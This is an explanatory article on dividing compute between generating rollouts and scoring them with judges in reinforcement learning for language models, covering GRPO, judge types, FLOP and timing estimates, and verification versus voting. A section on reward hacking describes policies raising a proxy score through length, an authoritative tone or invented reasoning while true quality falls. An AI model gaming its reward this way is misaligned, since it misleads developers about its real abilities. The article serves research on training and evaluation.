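# Trading inference compute between generating answers and evaluating them in reinforcement learning

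## How answers are scored in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards those that scored higher. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to write from a large body of text. The model answers a prompt several times, something scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and each complete answer it produces during training a *rollout*.

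Generating answers and scoring them both use computing power, or compute. Scoring used to take a negligible share, because the score came from a short program or one quick pass through a second model. A model that scores the policy's answers is called a *judge*, and some judges now write a long chain of reasoning before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that such a judge can use at least as much compute as the policy, since it has to grade every rollout.

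### One training step

Much current work uses the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the prompt is a grade-school problem discussed in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025). Tim cancels a $60 cable package and gets Netflix for $10 a month. He also gets Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off for bundling them. How much does he save? The bundle costs $16, so his new bill is $26 and he saves $34.

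Suppose the policy produces four rollouts, which end in 34, 42, 30 and 26. The 42 comes from charging for only one of the two bundled services, the 30 from forgetting the discount, and the 26 from giving the new bill as the answer. A program compares each answer with the answer key and gives 34, the correct answer, a score of 1 and the others 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43. The result, called the rollout's *advantage*, is +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others.

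Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of the first rollout more probable and those of the other three less probable. A clipping rule limits how much changing any one token's probability can improve the training objective, and many versions add a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model. The slightly changed policy then answers new prompts, and the process repeats. Liu and colleagues ran this loop for up to 1,200 steps with eight rollouts per prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per prompt.

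Advantages depend only on score differences within the group. If a judge gives every answer two points too many, the average also rises by two and the advantages don't change. If all four rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Scoring errors do harm when they favour one rollout over another. Suppose the scorer misses the mistake in the $42 answer and returns 1, 1, 0 and 0. The advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the $42 answer gets as much reinforcement as the right answer, and the right answer gets less than it did before.

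GRPO adds to the amount of scoring. PPO, an older standard algorithm, trains the policy alongside a critic, a second network that estimates how well an answer is likely to do. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and GRPO avoids it by using the group's average score as the baseline. An average over a few answers is a rough baseline, so GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than its predecessors, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and each sample needs a score.

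### What does the scoring

Scoring answers with a program takes almost no compute, less than any other method. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a program that compares the final answer with the answer key and returns 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 if they are not. For code, the program runs tests. Researchers call this kind of score a *verifiable reward*. It requires an answer key or a test suite, and a program that matches final answers does not check the reasoning that led to them.

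A *scalar reward model* can score answers when there is no answer key. It is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to widen the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers (*Reward Reasoning Model*, 2025). It processes the prompt and answer in one pass, without generating any text. It can also give a wrong answer a high score. The scalar model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave the $42 solution a correctness score of 0.999.

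An *answer-only judge* uses about the same amount of compute. It is a language model that reads the prompt, the answer and grading instructions, then immediately outputs its verdict. Liu and colleagues used answer-only judges that output a whole number from 0 to 9. For the reward, they took the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each. For example, a judge that puts 70% on 7 and 30% on 8 gives a reward of 7.3. Fractional rewards help in GRPO because they break ties.

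A *reasoning judge* produces a chain of thought before its verdict, which takes more compute than giving the verdict alone. One example is the *generative verifier* of Zhang and colleagues, which goes through a solution step by step, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The probability of "Yes" serves as the score. On the $42 solution, the written check reached the third step, recomputed the bundle at $16, and ended in "No". Language models produce text one token at a time, so a long check uses a lot of compute, and it can be longer than the answer under review. Liu and colleagues allowed their judges 4,096 tokens per verdict and their policies 2,048 per answer.

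Two checks by the same judge may disagree because the model samples each one at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled 32 checks of each solution, which requires generating 32 times as much text as a single check, and averaged the probability of "Yes". The average for the $42 answer was 0.0015.

All these judges work only from the text they are given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this text may lack the decisive fact, such as whether a software patch runs or whether a stated dosage matches current prescribing information. A judge with tools can retrieve a document or re-run the code, record the result, and may use it to choose the next check. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge that writes code, executes it and revises its reasoning based on the output.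 The compute such a judge needs is hard to predict, because the number of checks can depend on the results of earlier ones.

This ordering by compute applies to judges of equal size. A small model that reasons briefly can use less compute than a very large one that does not reason.

### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric scoring

In *pointwise* scoring, a judge reads one answer and returns a grade, for example on the 0-to-9 scale above. In *pairwise* scoring, it reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a *listwise* format, in which the judge ranks a whole set of answers.

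GRPO needs one score per rollout, which pointwise scoring gives directly. Pairwise verdicts must first be converted into scores. *Reward Reasoning Model* does this with a round-robin tournament, comparing every pair of answers and turning the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. Four rollouts then take 6 comparisons, eight take 28, and 64 take 2,016. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of the order in which the pair is presented, so Chen and colleagues judged each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. Comparing only some of the pairs saves compute. A knockout tournament also saves compute, taking only seven comparisons for eight answers, but it is designed to find a winner, and GRPO needs a score for every answer. Knockouts are better suited to *best-of-N*, which samples N answers and keeps the one judged best, with no training involved. Liu and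 colleagues used pointwise scoring in most of their experiments because, they said, it takes less compute.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for grading answers to a given prompt. In *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025), an answer scores 1 for each criterion it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it misses, and the reward is the weighted average of these scores. For example, an answer that meets a criterion of weight 2, partly meets one of weight 1 and misses another of weight 1 gets a reward of (2 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 0.625.

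A person or a model has to write the rubric. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that language models are worse at writing a rubric than at applying an existing one. Anything the rubric leaves out then distorts every score based on that rubric.

### Is checking easier than answering?

The hope that a judge can use little compute rests on a common belief that checking an answer takes less effort and skill than producing one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints but checking a completed grid is trivial. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning in general, since a solver must discover a chain of deductions to the conclusion, while a checker need only follow the one on the page. Checking is easier still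 when someone has marked the error, and a reader who would never have found the flaw in a long proof can often confirm it after being shown the line.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this belief on olympiad mathematics in *Hard2Verify*. Human experts labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by three leading models of the time, and each model then graded its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the models graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that a judge need not be as strong as the model it grades.

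That comparison favors the judges more than it appears to. A judge that passes every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are right, so its grading rate equals the solving rate. If it catches even one error without rejecting a correct step, its grading rate is higher. The weaker judges in the study did pass nearly every step. The judges' ranking also roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, which led Pandit and colleagues to suggest that some solving ability may be a precondition for checking. Solving ability does not seem to be enough, however. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to answer better brought no corresponding gain in checking its own answers.

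Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay may even take longer than writing the essay.

Long research reports have this problem severely. Their quality has several dimensions that vary with the question, and *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) concludes that they rarely have a single reliable verifier. Chen and colleagues compared judges with human experts on outputs that averaged over 9,000 tokens. Excluding creative writing, the model Qwen3-Max matched the experts' judgements 58% of the time unaided and 67% with reference material. A reference raised accuracy from 53% to 83% when the task was to judge whether a long piece of reasoning ended in the right answer, but it added only 12 and 5 points on two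 sets of research reports. A judge can check a final answer by comparing it with the reference, but a good report may look little like the reference report.

Wei observes that work done in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make checking easier. This works well in training because the developer writes them once and uses them on every rollout.

### Reward hacking

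Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score that stands in for what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which nobody can compute, from the proxy that the policy is trained on. *Reward hacking* happens when training moves the policy towards answers that raise the proxy while true quality stalls or falls. Early in training, the two usually rise together. Later, the policy produces kinds of answers that were rare in the judge's training data, and surface features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate their scores. Scoring by a program is also vulnerable, because a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same score of 1 as a sound derivation.

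Scoring errors do more harm when a model is trained on the scores than when the scores are only used to pick the best of several answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates best-of-N with a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Even at 4,096 samples, this judge gave half the improvement that a perfect one would have. Random error wastes effort, but picking from more samples still helps. Under reinforcement learning the errors stop being random, because every mistake that earns a high score makes answers of that kind more common. The paper cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the score from a fixed reward model kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* therefore argues that a verifier must be robust under optimization, as well as being sound and taking little compute to run. It finds all three properties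 only in formal domains such as proof checking, program execution and games.

The training score alone cannot reveal this, so researchers measure how much the policy really improved with a *reference evaluator* (some papers call it the "gold" judge), a stronger judge or an answer key that never scores rollouts during training. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, to label the training examples for their smaller judges and later to grade the resulting policies on about 1,000 held-out prompts. A reference evaluator that is itself a language model gives only partial protection, because a policy may learn to exploit its errors too.

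*DeepSeekMath* noted that an old reward model may no longer be good enough as the policy changes, and experimented with retraining it on the policy's newer answers. A developer can also use more compute for each verdict, by letting the judge reason or by sampling it repeatedly. The compute used to produce verdicts is *evaluator compute*, and it competes with *policy compute*, which is used to generate rollouts and update the policy. Compute for training the judge is counted separately. How should a developer divide a fixed compute budget between evaluator and policy compute? And can a judge that uses less compute than the policy keep distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones as the policy improves?

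## What scoring costs in a training run

Dividing a compute budget between answering and scoring requires a common unit, usually the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is a single addition or multiplication. Researchers can estimate a model's FLOPs from its size and the number of tokens it processes, without hardware measurements.

### Counting the operations

A language model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski et al., 2026) applies this estimate to both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOPs, with 2N for the forward pass and about 4N for the backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

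A rollout of T tokens thus takes 2NT FLOPs to generate and 6NT to learn from. For the judge, let M be its number of parameters and R the number of tokens it reads, which include the prompt, the answer and the grading instructions. Let W be the tokens it writes per verdict, and k the number of verdicts it gives on each rollout. Then:

policy compute per rollout = 2NT + 6NT = 8NT

evaluator compute per rollout = 2M × (R + kW)

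The number of verdicts multiplies W but not R, because the software that runs the judge can store the intermediate results of reading a text and reuse them for every verdict, a technique called prefix caching. Rollouts for the same prompt can likewise share the stored results of reading it, so the policy's reading is small enough to leave out.

Suppose the policy and the judge each have 8 billion parameters. The policy writes a rollout of 2,000 tokens, and the judge reads 2,500 tokens and writes 1,000. Generating the rollout takes 32 trillion FLOPs, the update takes 96 trillion and the verdict takes 56 trillion, so the judge uses 30% of the total. If the judge gives eight verdicts and caches the text, it reads the 2,500 tokens once and writes 8,000. Its compute rises to 168 trillion FLOPs, or 57% of the new total. Without caching, it would read the text eight times and its share would be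 78%.

These shares depend on the ratio of the two models' sizes, so they would be the same for two models of 80 billion parameters. The table below changes one thing at a time. In every row the judge reads the whole rollout plus 500 other tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per verdict.

| Case | Judge's share of FLOPs, one verdict | Judge's share of FLOPs, eight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, 2,000-token rollout | 30% | 57% |
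| Judge a quarter of the policy's size | 10% | 25% |
| Judge four times the policy's size | 64% | 84% |
| Equal sizes, 500-token rollout | 50% | 82% |
| Equal sizes, 10,000-token rollout | 22% | 32% |

Longer rollouts reduce the judge's share of compute because the policy must generate and learn from every extra token, while the judge only reads it. But reading takes 2N FLOPs per token and the policy's work takes 8N, so a judge of equal size that reads everything takes at least 20% of the total. The share can fall further if the judge sees only part of the rollout. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes a judge that graded the final answer without the preceding reasoning. If the policy writes 10,000 tokens and the judge reads only the last 1,500, plus the same 500 other tokens, one verdict takes 7% of the total.

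An answer-only judge writes almost nothing, but in the first case reading alone would still use 24% of the FLOPs. A single pass through a model as large as the policy was therefore not negligible in FLOPs, although it took negligible time.

The formula is rough because it ignores attention, the operations that relate each token to the ones before it, which take more compute as the text gets longer. It also omits two extra passes that many GRPO runs make over each rollout, one to recompute the policy's own probabilities and one through the reference copy of the model. Each pass adds 2NT, and including both lowers the 30% in the first row to 23%.

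### Why time does not follow the count

The judge in the example reads more tokens than it writes but spends nearly all its time writing. A model can process the tokens it reads in parallel, but it writes new tokens one at a time. For each new token, the chip must again fetch the model's parameters and the stored results for earlier tokens from memory. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this fetching as the main limit on how fast a policy generates rollouts, and the same limit applies to a judge that writes.

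On an H800, an NVIDIA chip, an 8-billion-parameter judge takes over a hundred times as long to write a single 1,000-token verdict as to read 2,500 tokens. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the chip as performing up to 989.5 trillion FLOPs per second and fetching 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the judge occupies 16 gigabytes. Reading the 2,500 tokens takes 40 trillion FLOPs, or 0.04 seconds at full speed. Writing the 1,000 tokens takes only 16 trillion FLOPs, but a chip that writes a single verdict has to fetch all 16 gigabytes again for each token, which takes 4.8 seconds in total.

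Chips avoid much of this waste by generating many texts at once and using each fetched parameter for all of them. On these figures, an H800 would need to generate about 300 verdicts together before the arithmetic took as long as fetching the parameters. A judge with spare capacity can therefore write eight verdicts on an answer in little more time than one, although the FLOPs for writing rise eightfold. A busy run may have no spare capacity, because hundreds of other rollouts also need grading.

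Gao and colleagues measured how much the balance of reading and writing matters by comparing two H800s with six H20s, which cost about the same in total. Each H20 does about a seventh as much arithmetic per second as an H800 but has slightly faster memory. On a game lasting 20 to 100 turns, in which the model keeps processing a growing history, the H800s took as little as 0.53 times as long as the H20s. On mathematics problems with few turns and long reasoning, the H20s took 0.49 to 0.79 times as long as the H800s. These tests timed policies, but by the same reasoning, an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge would probably run best on different hardware, which a FLOP count alone would not show.

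### An experiment on dividing a fixed budget

In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) used a count of this kind to study how to divide a fixed number of FLOPs among search (generating rollouts), learning (updating the policy) and reward (running a reward model). They tracked the share that went to learning.

They trained Qwen2.5 policies of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and varied the size of the matrices and the number of training steps within three compute budgets. With the 3-billion-parameter policy, they also compared different rewards. Three came from rules, such as whether the final answer was correct. Another came from a 7-billion-parameter *process reward model*, which scores the individual steps of a solution and was more than twice the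 size of the policy.

With rule-based rewards, the runs that reached the highest reward spent about 72% of their FLOPs on updates. The share was about 44% with the process reward model and about 45% with a simpler imitation of such a model.

Wilhelm and Kao warn against concluding that a policy with better feedback needs less updating, and the arithmetic supports them. Their formula includes reward-model compute for every rollout token and counts a LoRA update as a little over 85% of a full one. With 2 and 6 as the constants, and assuming the policy trains on every token it generates, a run without a reward model uses about 72% of its FLOPs on updates. A run with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 3-billion-parameter policy uses about 43% to 44% on updates and about 40% on the reward model. These shares don't depend on which run learned more. The drop from 72% to 44% comes largely from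 adding the reward model's compute to the total.

The tests after training are also inconclusive. On 500 problems from two mathematics benchmarks, the best policy trained with the process reward model solved 71.4%, three problems more than the best one trained only on whether the final answer was correct (70.8%). Accuracy was usually highest in the setting with the most updating, but a separate judge of reasoning quality rated a middle setting highest. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the best division depends on what one measures.

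The design also limited how much a better judge could help, because each prompt had only two rollouts. When two rollouts get different scores, GRPO gives them equal and opposite advantages, and the size of those advantages is the same whether the scores are far apart or nearly tied. A process reward model could change which rollout won or break a tie, but any other detail in its scores was lost. The study used one model family and few random seeds. In the runs that compared model sizes, predicting the average reward worked better than any curve based on the update share. Wilhelm and Kao also varied the judge's capacity, but they treat those runs as exploratory and leave them out of their main evidence. The paper is more useful for its accounting than as a guide to how much compute to give a judge.

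### Hardware and time in actual runs

Where scoring takes little compute, generation takes up most of the time in a training step. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time. It adds that the share depends on how much compute the reward takes to evaluate, among other things.

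Liu and colleagues reserved four machines for their reasoning judge and four for the policy, with eight A100 GPUs per machine. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge's machines account for 3,840 GPU-hours. The set-up was close to the worked example, with policies of between 4 and 8 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote 982 tokens per verdict on average. By the formula, such a judge uses about 30% of the FLOPs, but it had half the GPUs. Slow token generation explains part of the difference. Idle time may explain another part, because the GPU-hours include any time the judge's machines spent waiting for rollouts. *RLAR* (2026) also used equal numbers of GPUs, with eight H100s for training an 8-billion-parameter policy and eight older A100s for its reward models.

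Labiad and colleagues timed the parts of a training step. Their policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes hints for hard mathematics problems. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model then tries to solve each problem with the hints, and its success determines the policy's reward. For each problem, the policy writes eight lists of hints, and the frozen model writes 128 answers per list. The frozen model also checks each final answer against the answer key.

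A representative step took about 413 seconds: 300 for the frozen model's answers, 85 for judging, 18 for writing the hints and about 10 for updating the policy. Each verdict was a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", but judging still took 21% of the step because each problem required 1,024 verdicts, or 65,536 for a batch of 64 problems. The frozen model's answers are used only to produce the reward, so if they count as evaluation, scoring took 385 of the 413 seconds. This is an extreme case, but it could recur wherever work can be graded only by having another model use it.

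### Comparing every pair

Comparing every pair of G rollouts takes G(G − 1)/2 judge calls, so doubling the group size roughly quadruples the number of calls. When Liu and colleagues replaced their pointwise judge with a pairwise one, training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so they ran no larger pairwise experiments.

The formula gives a similar figure for the judge's work. In the worked example with eight rollouts per prompt, a pointwise judge makes eight calls, each reading 2,500 tokens and writing 1,000. A pairwise judge makes 28 calls, each reading 4,500 tokens because it compares two answers. The pairwise judge uses 5.5 times as many FLOPs, which raises the judge's share of the total from 30% to 71%. If the policy spent most of its time waiting for the judge, one would expect roughly a sixfold slowdown.

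*Nemotron 3 Nano* avoids most of these comparisons. Its training used 16 responses per prompt and a reasoning judge with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active per token. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 calls per prompt. The developers instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one with the next, which takes 16. Every response appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces the effect of order without extra calls. But each score rests on only two comparisons. NVIDIA went back to comparing all pairs for a later model, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives the quality of the training signal as the reason.

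Judge calls can also grow quadratically with group size without pairwise comparisons. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a rival method that writes a separate rubric for every rollout and applies each rubric to the whole group, so eight rollouts take 64 judge calls. The paper's own method writes one rubric per prompt, so the same group takes eight calls and an update with 512 rollouts takes 512. Its judge has 1.7 billion parameters and the policy it scores has 8 billion.

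### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric also multiplies the judge's compute if the judge checks one criterion per call. In the medical dataset HealthBench, a training prompt averages about 11 criteria. If an equal-sized judge reads the 2,500 tokens from the worked example for each criterion and answers only yes or no, it uses 77% of the FLOPs. Putting the criterion at the end of the judge's prompt lets the software reuse its computation for everything before it. With 50 tokens per criterion, the judge's share then falls to 28%.

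Another solution is to grade all the criteria in one call. *RubricEM* (2026) does this for a policy that produces long records of its work, and its developers estimate that it cuts the cost of an outside judge by 60 to 70%. Each batch still takes 32 calls to write rubrics and 256 to score rollouts. By step 1,400, the run had needed about 358,000 scoring calls, in addition to 10,368 GPU-hours for the main training. Even when a developer writes the rubrics in advance, judging recurs at every step, and in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) the judge calls took up most of the training time.

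A much smaller judge can cut judging time by far more than it cuts total training time. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with two different judges. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdict on each criterion, and the other was a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and generates no text. Judge time was 24.98 hours with the larger judge and 2.33 hours with the probe, a reduction by a factor of almost 11. The whole run took only about a fifth less time with the probe, 8 hours 52 minutes instead of 11 hours 12 minutes, because many judge calls ran in parallel and generating answers and updating the policy took as long as before. The policy trained with the probe also scored higher on the rubrics, at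 0.643 compared with 0.594 for the one trained with the larger judge.

Running judge calls in parallel also keeps training time from growing as fast as the number of calls. *EvoRubrics* (2026) quadrupled the number of judge calls and trained a second model to write rubrics, and training time rose by 78%. In *RRC* (2026), a ranking method that needed more judge computation lengthened training by about a quarter, from 10.5 to 13.2 hours.

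Judges that run on remote services add delays that FLOP counts don't include. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that scoring took a substantial share of training time, partly because their remote judge responded slowly and limited simultaneous calls. Five hundred steps with fixed rubrics took 25 hours. They estimate 51 hours for their own method, which rewrites criteria during training and regrades the affected answers, and 60 hours for an older method that adds new criteria. Both methods also generate extra rollouts, which account for some of the increase.

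### Long agent tasks

When the policy is an agent that uses tools over many steps, a judge may take little of the training time and still waste hardware. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to fix software on 32 H800 GPUs. A training step without failures took 366 seconds on average. Generation took 54% of that time, updating the policy 23%, and setting up the software environments 15%. The remaining 8% covered everything else, including scoring.

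In one reinforcement learning run, Gao and colleagues reserved four of the 32 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter judge, which used only 7.4% of their capacity on average. Rollouts finish at irregular times, so the judge is idle for long stretches and then receives many at once. Moving the judge to a shared service that assigns GPUs on demand raised GPU utilization from 6% to 88%. It also halved the time for rollouts, because the four reserved GPUs could generate them instead. Gao and colleagues later ran their system for a week on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Qoder, a commercial product.

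A judge can also start before the agent has finished. *SeekJudge* (2026) scores agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the judge started only after each attempt ended, the overhead was 18.3 seconds per round of interaction, most of it spent waiting for verdicts. Judging the early steps while the agent kept working reduced the overhead to 7.9 seconds.

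## Dividing a fixed budget between more answers and more checks

Researchers have measured the tradeoff between generating and checking answers most carefully without training. A fixed model answers a question many times, and a rule picks one of the answers. All the compute goes to either generating or checking answers, so researchers can compare how accurate the chosen answer is under different splits of the same budget.

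### Checking compared with voting

The simplest selection rule, *majority voting* or self-consistency, needs no judge and returns the most common final answer. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares majority voting with a generative verifier. In the verifier method, a model writes S answers to each problem, then the same model, either prompted or fine-tuned to verify, checks each answer V times. The answer with the highest average score over its V checks is selected.

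If writing one answer takes 1 unit of compute and a check is λ times as long as an answer, S answers with V checks each take S(1 + λV) units. This is the FLOP formula for a generator and a verifier of equal size, leaving out the compute for reading. The fine-tuned verifiers could write up to 2,048 tokens per check, and answers could be up to 1,024 tokens, so λ was 2. Eight answers with four checks each then take 8 × (1 + 2 × 4) = 72 units, 8 for the answers and 64 for the checks. The fair comparison is with a vote over 72 answers, which takes the same compute.

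Earlier studies had instead given both methods the same number of answers, which makes checking look efficient. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B needed only a quarter as many answers to match voting when it checked each answer 32 times. But each checked answer took 65 units of compute, so the total was about 16 times as high as for voting. When Singhi and colleagues also varied the number of checks, the verifier still needed 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Other models showed the same pattern with different multiples. AIME, in the table below, is a harder contest for American high-school students.

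| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

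Checking eventually outperforms voting because voting stops improving. On MATH, voting levelled off at around 128 answers, since further votes only confirm the answer the model gives most often. Checking helped most on hard problems, improving results by up to 30% in relative terms at the highest difficulty level. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows why difficulty matters. On prompts where most samples were right, voting was nearly perfect and a trained verifier added nothing. The verifier's gains came from the other prompts. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it cut the selection error from 24.7% to 3.1% on prompts with both right and wrong answers.

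The quality of the checks also affects how much compute is needed. Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on checks written by GPT-4o, a stronger model that could see the reference solutions. The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than one that was only prompted to reach the same accuracy. All these multiples are rough because the test sets were small. The MATH subset had 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is at most five problems.

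### How the best split changes with the budget

Singhi and colleagues also asked how to divide a growing budget between answers and checks. They tried many combinations of the number of answers, S, and the number of checks per answer, V, found the best combination at each budget C, and fitted power laws to the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best S grew as C^0.57 and the best V as C^0.39. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B.

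With the first pair of exponents, a budget ten times as large should go toward about 3.7 times as many answers and 2.5 times as many checks of each. From its fits, the paper recommends that the number of answers grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per answer. These figures are ratios of the exponents, so when the number of checks per answer doubles, the number of answers should rise by a factor of 2.8 to 4. The ratio for Qwen-2.5-7B is 2.3, slightly above the recommended range.

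The formula implies that as the budget grows, a larger share of it should go to checking. That share is λV/(1 + λV), which rises with V, the number of checks per answer. With λ = 2, four checks per answer take 89% of the compute and ten take 95%. The number of answers grows faster than the number of checks per answer, but every new answer needs its own checks. When checking beats voting, most of the compute goes to the judge.

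### Repeats with newer models and better statistics

In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested more elaborate checking with Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, two open models from 2025. Their system rewrites a solution as a chain of steps, has judges examine each step, and gives no answer if it cannot certify the chain. They tested it on 100 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The system generated about as many tokens per question as eight ordinary answers.

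The system certified an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right. A vote over eight answers, with its agreement threshold set to answer 35% of the questions, was right 82.9% of the time. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test does not show which method is more accurate. A vote over 30 answers did better than the system on both measures, answering 41% of the questions with 92.7% accuracy, but used 1.57 times as many tokens in total. The system also wasted part of its checking budget. In a diagnostic run with a different configuration, 52 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge because the model failed to rewrite the solution in a valid form.

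*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested older models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but counted every token and reported confidence intervals. It compared seven methods, including self-criticism, debate and picking the best of several answers, with voting, which chooses the most common answer. None reliably beat voting in any of 36 comparisons using the same number of tokens. In the cleanest test, the model either picked the best of eight answers it had written or the same eight were put to a vote. Voting scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on two mathematics benchmarks with the smallest model, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher with the largest, differences too small to distinguish from zero. The disadvantage of checking may therefore keep shrinking as models improve, although the largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters.

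In Mirzaei's experiments and those of Singhi and colleagues, models checked their own work or that of a near copy, so the results may understate what a different verifier could do. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gain little from checking their own solutions, and that the gain shrinks as the solver's and the verifier's solutions become more alike. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem is apparently likely to accept the same mistake when checking.

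A system can also check only where voting is uncertain. *ReSolve* (2026) samples four answers and continues only if they disagree or one is missing. It improved on a four-answer vote and used 46 to 47% fewer tokens than an eight-answer vote, but it was not shown to be more accurate than the eight-answer vote.

### What very large amounts of checking can do

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, argue for checking at budgets where voting has stopped improving. They sampled 200 answers per question from Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the same model check each answer 50 times. When the top three scores were close and the answers disagreed, the model also compared the answers in pairs, 100 times per pair. On 15 AIME problems, checking solved 8 and voting over the same 200 answers solved 4. On 140 logic puzzles, checking solved 97 and voting solved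 75. More votes did not help on the AIME problems, where 1,000 votes solved 3 and 50 votes did as well as 10,000.

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions ended in the wrong answer 1, and only one reached the correct answer, 601. Voting would select 1, and generating more solutions would not change that. Selecting the solution with the highest score from the checks would give 601, because the correct solution scored 0.98, while the highest-scoring wrong answer scored 0.76 and solutions ending in 1 scored 0.36.

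Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the pool of answers grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that might fool the judge. They looked only at questions where at least one sampled answer was right, and kept the number of checks per answer at 50. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written and so easier to verify.

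Comparing answers with each other also helped. Checking solved 457 of 500 MATH problems without the pairwise step and 467 with it, while voting solved 460. *V1* (2026) also found that, with the same total budget, having a model compare its solutions in pairs gave better results than scoring them one at a time. Its method chooses which pairs to compare so that it doesn't have to compare them all.

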